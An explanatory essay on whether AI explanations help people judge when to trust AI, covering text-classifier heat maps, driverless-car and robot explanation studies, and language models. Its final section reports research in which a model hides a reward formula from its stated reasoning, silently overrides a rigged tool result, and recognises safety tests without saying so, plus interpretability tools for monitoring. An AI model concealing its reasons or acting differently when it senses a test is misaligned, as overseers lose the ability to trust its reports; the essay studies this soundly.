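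Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and they earned more for being accurate. For the reviews, an extra bonus started above 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it just by copying the AI.

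On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89% when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and was 88% when they also saw highlighting for the recommended answer. In all three tasks, no explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing the AI's confidence.

The averages combine two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. If so, explanations are most dangerous when people can't easily check the answer themselves.

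The researchers took the arguments for correct law school answers from a preparation book and wrote similar ones for the wrong answers, so the arguments had nothing to do with how the AI had reached its answers. They were plausible but not faithful, like "disappointed" in the film review. To the editor, that word shaded in red looks like proof that the review is negative. Without the shading, she might have read to the end and changed the label.

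Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. Doing so only when the AI was unsure made people agree with it less often in those cases, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one themselves, so doubt alone isn't enough to make them more accurate.

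The problem may persist with AI models newer than those of 2020. In the small 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw an argument for a language model's answer also accepted slightly more of the wrong answers, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be wrong about how much they have understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the classic experiments on this, published by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood things such as zips and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation. People overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such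 as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and have since found it for other devices and for government policies.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI produce the same illusion. Their participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan applications with an AI's prediction of how likely each borrower was to default. Red cells had raised the predicted risk and blue cells had lowered it, so this was a heat map for a table instead of a text. People explored it, wrote down how they thought the AI worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. They then saw how many they had got right. Along the way, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7:

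| Stage | 40 people with a moderator | 107 people online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The shading made the online participants feel they understood the AI better. But on average they got only 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 for random guessing, and after seeing their results they rated their understanding lower than before they had any explanations. The moderated group did slightly better, with 2.85 correct, and had already become more modest about their understanding when they had to put it into words.

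A low test score would make most people rate themselves lower, so the final drop is not surprising. The test was also quite hard, because on six of the questions people had to pick the correct risk range out of five. Everyone had seen the shading before taking the test, so we can't tell from the study how much the shading taught them. But people in the study were most confident just after exploring the explanations, which is when a company would be most likely to ask them for feedback.

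The shaded table explained individual predictions, but the test was about how the AI behaves in general. An editor who has seen fifty heat maps with sensible words in red may feel that she knows how the program works, even though none of those reviews mentioned Iran and she hasn't seen how the program treats reviews that do.

Being busy might make people overestimate their understanding more. Gaviria and Corredor asked 255 students how well they understood events in their country's history, and gave some of them a demanding memory task at the same time. The task had no direct effect on how much they overestimated their understanding. An unplanned follow-up analysis found that students who did badly on the memory task overestimated themselves more, but this finding needs a separate test. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes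 answers easier to get, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

### True explanations that people reject

Now suppose the heat map is faithful and shades "Iran". The editor thinks no well-made program would judge a film by the country it is about, so she decides the heat map must be broken and ignores it from then on. She should have concluded that the heat map had correctly revealed a fault in the program.

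Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a related case, in which the highlighting looks random because the program uses it in a way that makes no sense to people. They argue that users will then lose trust in even a reasonable decision, but they didn't test this.

A participant in Schuff and colleagues' English study reacted much as the editor did. They gave a full stop shaded red only 3 out of 7, explaining that they weren't sure why a full stop would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". They relied on their own idea of what matters in a sentence over what the display showed. But the shading was random, so they weren't rejecting a true explanation, and one comment isn't enough to tell how common this reaction is.

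Sensible caution is easily confused with this failure. A participant in Bansal and colleagues' study wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and that this made them wary of its advice. If the highlighting was faithful, the participant was using it as they should, because they believed the explanation and doubted the AI.

Neither Schuff and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues set out to measure how often people reject true explanations, so we can't learn this from their results. To measure it, researchers would need a program whose reasons they know and faithful explanations of its decisions, some that fit people's expectations and some that don't. They would also have to ask separately whether people believe the explanation and whether they agree with the decision.

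### When the designer sees only satisfied users

Suppose the film website surveys its editors and finds that most are satisfied with the explanations. Editors who never look at the shading have no reason to complain about it. Those who misread it think they have understood it, and those who believe a false explanation may be the most satisfied. The complaints will come mainly from editors who saw "Iran" in red and thought it was absurd. If the designer responds by switching to a method that shades "disappointed" instead, the complaints will stop, but the editors will approve more wrong labels.

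More participants in Bansal and colleagues' survey found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations, but people were not significantly more accurate with those explanations. For beer reviews, 70% found the help useful with highlighting that the researchers had chosen by hand, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for law school questions with written arguments. The researchers didn't test these differences in perceived usefulness for statistical significance.

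Low ratings can be misleading too. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after they saw explanations, yet said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much they still didn't know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard. The paper also cites research in which very detailed explanations improved people's understanding but lowered their own rating of it. Designers may therefore drop a useful explanation because ratings didn't go up.

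The designer therefore needs to find out what editors do with the explanations. Usage logs can show whether editors open them, but not whether they read them. To learn how an editor interprets the shading, the designer can ask her whether the label would change if "Hawaii" replaced "Iran". To find out whether editors believe the explanations too readily, the designer can mix in reviews with labels known to be wrong and compare how many of those labels they approve with and without the shading. When an editor complains that the shading makes no sense, the designer should check whether it is faithful before changing it, because the editor may have found a fault in the program.

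## What stops explanations from building trust in vehicles and robots?

A passenger in a driverless car has only a moment to work out why it braked, and a mistake by the car could injure her. An editor who doubts a label on a film review can reread the review, and nobody gets hurt if she is wrong. Unlike the editor, the passenger can often check an explanation by looking out of the window. If the car announces a cyclist and she sees a pedestrian, she knows something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the cameras, the steering or only the choice of words.

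A passenger in a driverless car usually has little control over it. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025), a review of research on driverless cars, argues that when people have no control over a vehicle, how safe they feel depends mainly on how much they trust it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to want explanations that raise trust, but these explanations harm passengers when they raise trust in a bad car.

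### Disclosure of real faults

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. Each person took three rides of about four minutes through a simulated town while a voice announced what the car was doing and what was around it. The car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

On one of the three rides, the announcements were vague, calling traffic lights "traffic signs", pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". Such wording hides any mistakes the car makes in recognising things. The announcements on the other two rides were specific, so mistakes showed. On one of these rides, only one announcement out of 22 was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 out of 24 were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist, and at a green light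 it said the car was moving because the light was switched off.

After each ride, participants rated their feelings on seven-point scales. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average | Vague wording | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
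| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People were significantly more anxious and made significantly more button presses on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. They also felt significantly less safe on it than on the other specific ride, but not significantly less safe than on the vague ride. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors.

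Passengers felt just as safe with specific announcements that were nearly always right as with vague ones, though Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague wording to feel safest. The researchers conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's perception is nearly perfect. The safety scores, 4.93 and 4.89, are too close to show this, but the written comments give it some support. Ten described the specific announcements on the ride with one error as plausible, compared with two for the vague ones.

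The paradox in the paper's title is that details which help engineers and remote operators may only unsettle passengers. (Margondai and colleagues used the same phrase differently, for losing the feeling of being in charge.) The experiment had a weakness, because each kind of announcement was tested on a different route. Passengers made one comment about aggressive driving on the vague ride, and three and five on the two specific rides, so the route may account for some of the anxiety. People may also have judged the same driving more harshly once they doubted the car.

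### Was the anxiety a mistake?

The researchers made sure that the recognition errors never affected the driving, so nothing went wrong on any of the rides. The worried passengers didn't know this, and a few minutes of good driving is very little evidence that a car is safe. Even if a car crashed every two minutes on average, about one in ten rides of this length would pass without a crash. Omeiza and colleagues point out that in heavier traffic a car may need to identify exactly what is in front of it, because a bicycle and a motorcycle can look alike but move very differently.

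A better test is whether people's feelings changed with the quality of the system. With specific wording, average anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93 when the share of wrong announcements went from about 5% to 50%. Vague announcements would have sounded the same in a good car and a bad one, so they couldn't have helped passengers tell the two apart. One participant wrote that general words made it feel "like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", but this added trust wasn't calibrated to how well the car understood them.

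The anxiety was therefore mostly a sensible response to what looked like a poor system, and the specific explanations had worked. We can't tell whether people were anxious to the right degree, because the study didn't measure how dangerous such a car would be on a real road. Another limitation is that the researchers added the errors by editing the announcements, so the simulated car didn't have the faults its passengers heard about.

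### Robots that admit to failing

Vague wording can't hide a robot's mistake from a co-worker who sees it drop something. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot during construction-style tasks. Trust started at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one. The robot's facial and audio expressions then restored most of the lost trust in the delivery task and some of it in an information-gathering task.

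Expressing regret doesn't make a robot less likely to fail again, so this recovery in trust isn't necessarily good. Optimistic participants treated a single error as a normal part of working with robots and asked for no new evidence. Pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot visibly corrected its mistake, which is a better basis for deciding whether to rely on it again.

Explanations can also help after a robot refuses a request. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that would not help them right away. Trust fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but it recovered better over time when the robot did. This recovery is easier to justify than one that follows an apology, because a robot with something more urgent to do isn't malfunctioning.

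The severity of a failure also affects how much an explanation helps. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Correia and colleagues in which a robot's justifications reduced the effect of a failure when the consequences were less serious. This is reassuring if the same holds in hospitals and factories, where people shouldn't forgive a dangerous fault just because a robot gives a good explanation. But games and laboratory tasks provide little evidence about that, since nobody in them is in real danger.

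### Conflict with what the passenger sees

The explanation may be wrong even when the driving is good. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) had 232 people in the United States watch videos of a simulated driverless car dealing with situations such as roadworks, a flat tyre or a pedestrian in the road. Kaufman's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), reprints the study as a chapter.

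Each person watched nine driving situations in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation, which was shown on the dashboard and spoken aloud. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason by calling the pedestrian a cyclist. The third also got the action wrong, saying that the car was merging right.

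| Average rating from 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People also said whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control. They chose to rely on the car 36.5% of the time after an accurate explanation, 24.3% after a wrong reason and 16% when the action was wrong as well. All these differences were highly significant.

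Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, because the driving was the same. But an explanation is also evidence about the driving. If the system that steers also writes the messages, a car that announces a merge while braking in its lane may not have proper control of its actions, and its passengers are right to worry. If a separate program writes the messages, a wrong message is weak evidence about the driving, and passengers should lose confidence only in the messages.

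People in the study seem to have treated the messages as clues to the driving. When an explanation described a wrong action, confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if that action would have caused a crash. Passengers in real cars may not know how closely the system that talks to them is connected to the one that drives. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, is adding a talking assistant based on Google's Gemini. Leggett (2026), in *Waymo to add Gemini AI assistant to robotaxi*, reports that it operates independently of the driving system. If the assistant makes a mistake about the journey, passengers may therefore lose confidence in the driving for no good reason.

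Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the driving system and the explanation system, so that passengers can see that the car still drives well when its explanations fail. They add that separate indicators could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

The effects may be smaller outside the experiment. Participants watched the same clip three times with different wording, so they would have noticed the wording and may have guessed that the researchers were interested in it. They were also mostly young women, with an average age of 23.6. Their overall trust in driverless cars was about the same before and after the study, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well afterwards.

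These errors were easy to see for someone watching the road, but a passenger looking at her phone might believe the explanation about the cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to overlook errors in explanations and believe the system. Such passengers would keep trusting the system only because they hadn't noticed its errors.

Neither this experiment nor the one by Omeiza and colleagues included a machine that behaved badly but explained itself convincingly, and Winikoff's survey didn't either. The two experiments therefore can't show whether explanations would stop someone from trusting a car that is about to make a mistake.

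### The wrong level of detail

Vague wording hid errors in the Oxford simulator, but it also annoyed people. Six comments called the vague announcements unintelligible and five called them vague, while nobody made either complaint about the specific ones. One participant would have been more comfortable hearing that a traffic light was red or green than that there was a "traffic sign". People complained about repetition after all three rides, so those complaints probably stemmed more from how often the voice spoke than from how specific it was.

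In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people online videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. One explanation only stated what the car was doing, a second also gave the reason, and a third gave the same reason with soothing, empathetic words.

Compared with a bare statement, giving a reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and giving a reason with soothing words lowered it by 0.34, though the difference between the two was not significant. Both also raised trust. The soothing words made people feel better by a further 0.18 points, but they contained no information about the car. A badly designed car could use the same words, so any trust they add has nothing to do with how well the car drives.

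None of the versions changed how much people intended to use driverless cars. People who watched emergency braking rated the risk no higher than people who watched the car follow another vehicle, which suggests that the videos didn't feel dangerous. The results may not hold for people who have just experienced emergency braking in a real car.

Too much detail can also be a problem, especially for people who are busy. Kaufman also tested an AI coach for racing drivers and recommends fitting its instructions to what learners can take in. But unlike a taxi passenger, a learner on a race track has to steer while listening, so this is only indirect evidence about driverless taxis.

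### Bad timing

A good explanation can come at a bad moment. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, compared two ways of timing announcements in a simulated driverless car. One version of the car spoke immediately at every event. The other, selective version could speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or stay silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance. All 41 participants tried both versions and rated them on seven-point scales:

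| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Interruption: always speaks / selective | Usefulness: always speaks / selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Using a phone on and off | Immediate | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Using a phone on and off | Delayed | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
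| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Waiting made the announcements feel less like interruptions without making them significantly less useful. Silence also reduced interruption, but people found it much less useful than an announcement, even when they could see the event for themselves.

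On average, people trusted the car's decisions about when to speak almost equally in both versions (4.95 and 4.96). But those who had trusted driverless cars more before the experiment tended to prefer the selective version on this measure, while those who had trusted them less tended to prefer constant announcements (the correlation was 0.72). Someone who already assumes that the car has seen the pedestrian can easily accept silence, but for a sceptic, as one participant put it, silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

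If a car is silent whether or not it has noticed a pedestrian, the passenger has to wait and see whether it brakes. A brief signal would let her know sooner, provided it depended on what the car had detected. If the car played the same reassuring sound at every crossing, she couldn't tell from it whether the car had detected anyone.

Leaving out explanations is a worse choice for passengers who can't see the road. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) examined what blind and low-vision passengers need from fully automated vehicles. They were used to trusting others in daily life, but that trust had limits, and timely explanations and consistent behaviour were critical to keeping it. If the car explained nothing that was visible through the windscreen, they would lack information that sighted passengers get by looking.

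Explanations can also come before the car acts. After the vague ride in the Oxford simulator, participants made seven complaints about timing, and one person wanted to be told that the car was going to stop a few metres before it did. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported on a University of Michigan simulator study in which 32 people received different explanations. The Forum described advance explanations as building trust, but they did not significantly reduce anxiety or mental workload. Jin and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that advance explanations do reduce anxiety, which is a stronger claim than the Forum made.

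There is little evidence that spoken explanations build more trust than written ones, even though speech seems better suited to passengers looking at their phones. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti (2025) gave half of 36 people spoken explanations and half written ones in a virtual reality car. Average trust was 0.25 points higher with speech, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the study could have missed a real effect.

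### An answer to a different question

People working with a robot may care more about what they should do next than about why it failed. Khanna and colleagues had 55 people work with a robot to fill a shelf. When the robot couldn't pick up, carry or place an object, it asked for help and gave one of three levels of explanation. The shortest named only the failed action, the medium one added the cause, and the fullest also mentioned what the robot had done successfully and made a more precise request.

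When the robot couldn't pick something up, everyone helped successfully in the first round, whatever it said, because the problem and the solution were obvious. But when it couldn't reach the right place on the shelf, only two of the 11 people who heard "Place it for me" succeeded, as the request didn't say where the object should go. According to the researchers, people may have put the object on the upper shelf because they didn't realise the robot couldn't reach the lower one. The fullest explanation asked people to put the object in the location the robot couldn't reach, and 20 of 33 succeeded.

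By the third round, the success rate was still 18% for people who had always heard the shortest explanation, compared with 45% for those who had always heard the medium one and 73% for those who had always heard the fullest. Hearing the cause helped here because people could work out the right shelf from it. But the extra words about the cause didn't always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, six of 11 people succeeded in the first round with the medium explanation, compared with nine of 11 with the shortest, though a difference of three people may be due to chance.

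In the first round, people's satisfaction with the explanation did not differ significantly between the levels, so here too, ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

The short explanation given by Winikoff's rescue drone had a similar fault, because it left out the drone's low battery. There is little evidence on this for cars because researchers usually choose the messages in advance. A passenger may hear that the car stopped for a cyclist when she wants to know whether she will miss her train, but none of the driving experiments measured how often explanations fail to answer the passenger's question.

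### No power to act on what is learned

Workers in the shelf experiment could act on an explanation immediately by moving the object. Passengers in the Oxford simulator had a button for reporting that they felt unsafe, but pressing it didn't change the ride. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt unable to, because the incorrect announcements had left them worried and checking every decision the car made, even though they had no way to intervene.

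Omeiza and colleagues note that the same information could help a remote operator decide when to take over, or help engineers improve the car's perception. Whether to disclose a fault therefore depends partly on what the listener can do about it. Passengers can still decide not to take another ride, so this isn't a good reason to withhold the information from them, but it is a reason to give them something they can do during the current ride. According to Leggett, passengers in Waymo's cars can ask the new assistant to request that the car pull over, but the assistant has no other control over the car's movement or route.

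Avgousti tested whether having some control affects passengers' comfort. Participants tried a ride with no explanations or controls, one with two buttons for alerting the car or intervening, and one with both the buttons and explanations. Of the 36 participants, 32 found the last version the most comfortable. But 12 preferred having neither to having only the buttons, perhaps because they didn't know when to press them without explanations.

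The thesis concludes that the buttons increased trust among people who viewed them positively. The 17 people who liked the buttons did trust the car more than the other 19, with averages of 5.03 and 4.35, but everyone in this comparison had the buttons, so it can't show what effect they had. People who trusted the car may have liked everything about it more. The study also had no ride that offered explanations without buttons, so it can't separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of being able to act.

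Giving people control also lets researchers measure trust by what people do. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), participants decide before each medicine delivery whether to let a robot make it alone or steer the robot themselves. If the robot fails, it responds with a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. Researchers can compare people's choices with how often the robot succeeds to see whether their trust is misplaced, as it would be if a denial led them to hand over more deliveries to an unreliable robot.

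### Evidence from robotaxis on the road

Nearly all of these results come from simulators, videos and laboratories, even though driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. Hamid and colleagues cite an analysis of 7.14 million miles of driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Research with real passengers has begun. Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, studied how riding experience and the in-car interface affect trust and comfort on public roads. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) tracks trust during a person's first trip.

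There is still little field evidence on whether explanations help robotaxi passengers judge when to rely on the car, so the best clues come from what passengers say. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found that users' trust was associated with good earlier rides, no news of accidents, confidence in government oversight and knowledge of the technology. A car's explanation of why it just braked has little to do with most of these factors.

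Some of these passengers also trusted the cars less in bad weather, which affects the cameras and sensors, and one said they wouldn't take a robotaxi where there were many pedestrians. Another trusted the cars a great deal because he knew roughly what the driving software could handle and on which roads. A passenger could learn that from explanations of individual manoeuvres only after many rides, including some on which the car struggled.

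## Does reading a language model's reasoning make it explainable?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write pages about how they reached an answer and then respond to follow-up questions, while a driverless car gives its passengers only a sentence or two about why it braked. If the language models' explanations were accurate, users would have little need for heat maps or dashboard messages.

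An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a reason to doubt that reading a language model's reasoning makes it explainable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt, a set of instructions that chatbot users normally don't see, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 42. It almost always gave an even number with the formula and always gave an odd one without it. The formula must therefore have caused the even answers, but the model never mentioned it.

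Someone who wants to know why the answer was 42 could look in four places:

| Source | What it contains | What it leaves out | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Every number the model calculates with | What the numbers mean and which training data produced them | Researchers and engineers |
| An analysis of its internal activity | Some of the information in its calculations at one moment | Whatever the method misses | Specialists with access to the weights |
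| Its chain of thought | The text it wrote on the way to its answer | Any calculation it did without writing | Anyone who can follow the subject |
| An explanation it writes on request | A reason in plain words | Possibly the real reason | Anyone |

The sources that are easiest to read come with the weakest guarantee that they reflect what the model did.

### Published weights

Some companies publish a model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can download and run it. A researcher can then repeat every calculation behind an answer, but nothing in those billions of multiplications and additions shows which ones relate to a particular concept, such as even numbers.

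Weights also don't show where a behavior came from. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues eventually found training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. Someone with only the weights could have reproduced the behavior without finding those examples.

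Researchers disagree about how hard the weights are to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network made sense to researchers. With an improved design, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them do.

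*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises newer evidence from Goodfire on language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seem to have a single job. According to the same post, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for models with secret designs.

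Even if Cammarata is right about all the neurons, users would gain little directly. Each part of the network would have a meaning, which Lipton calls decomposability, but there would still be too many parts for anyone to follow. Specialists would benefit more, because they could look up the neurons that mattered for an answer and write the explanation themselves.

### Turning internal activity into words

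While a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. These depend on the conversation, so they can show what the model is doing with a particular question. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable parts until it could explain them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had changed its priorities, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had also given up on ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025.

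Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which uses three copies of the same model. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies an activation, which is a list of numbers. The second describes that activation in ordinary language. The third receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the numbers. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. If the third copy can rebuild the numbers from the text alone, the text must contain much of their information.

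The researchers measure how close the copies get with the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many examples. The score is 1 if the third copy rebuilds every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. Initial training of the copies on summaries of the text the model was reading brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

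So the descriptions lose information, and the researchers can measure how much, which is unusual for an explanation in plain words. But the score measures numerical accuracy, not meaning, so a description could score 0.8 and still omit the one fact a user needed.

Nothing in the training requires the text to be true or even readable. The second copy could have learned a code, such as hiding information in the order of its bullet points. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' meaning.

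Rewriting the descriptions to make them coherent did lower the score substantially, as did cutting them to two or three sentences. The writing also got steadily worse during training, while the descriptions became more informative. A user would probably prefer the short, coherent version, which has lost more information.

### How researchers check the descriptions

Some claims in the descriptions are easy to check because they concern the text the model was reading, and many of these are false. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

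Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, since nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. One approach is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was going to use "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the third copy turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

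The researchers did the same for the odd-number question. The descriptions included the fact that even numbers earned a reward, which was missing from the model's answer. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and fed the difference back in, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is fairly good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer.

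Such tests are necessary because a convincing description proves very little. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Because the researchers deliberately left out a statistical correction, a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that several popular methods of analysing neural networks can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good reconstruction score isn't conclusive either, because even a random network's activations contain information about its input. Editing the description is a better test because it shows whether the model uses that information.

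Ordinary users would struggle with these descriptions even if they were always true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says each activation's description is hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) long. A 500-word answer has about 650 tokens. If each token had a 150-word description, the descriptions would total nearly 100,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, for only one layer of the network. Somebody has to choose which descriptions matter, and the user has to trust that choice.

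Specialists need help too. In another test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive that made it do odd things, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI agents that investigated the model using these descriptions identified the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Even with the descriptions, the agents failed in most attempts.

People who use Claude also can't apply the method to it themselves, because they don't have access to its activations, so they depend on what Anthropic reports. Anthropic has released trained versions of the method for several open models, and anyone can try it on those.

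### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each written step becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards. A reader who finds a wrong number in one of the steps may have found the reason for a wrong answer. But the model also does calculations to produce each word, and these may not appear in the text.

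Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where reading a model's output would mislead a user. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A user who saw only the reply would assume the number came from the tool, while one who saw the whole exchange might suspect a copying error or a lie.

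The descriptions of Claude's activations suggested instead that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A second method, which traces how much each part of the network contributes to an output, supported this. Both numbers had influenced the reply, but 491 had more influence. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when Claude gave its answer. The researchers therefore think that the model registered the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

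Anthropic has also estimated how often a model leaves something relevant out of its written reasoning. One safety test checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16% of cases, the descriptions contained signs that Claude had recognised the test, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Someone who reads only the model's reasoning in a test could therefore miss signs that it recognised the test, and so misjudge how it would behave outside one.

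These percentages are rough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a conversation if any one of 50 randomly chosen descriptions contained such a sign. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, about 5% of conversations would count. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than that, at least when the subject isn't testing. But the method flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were about designing tests, so it may sometimes have picked up the topic of a conversation rather than a suspicion about it.

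As models improve, their written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A user could get a correct answer with a short, tidy chain of thought that leaves out most of the reasoning behind it.

### Explanations on request

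If the user who got 42 asks why the number isn't odd, the model might apologise for a careless slip. That explanation would be plausible, since people make such slips, and the user would have no reason to suspect that a formula was involved.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) calls such self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". They are plausible partly because developers train language models to write coherent, helpful text and because the models tend to agree with their users. How plausible an explanation seems also depends on the reader. An explanation that uses medical terms may impress a patient even when a doctor would notice that its reasoning is wrong.

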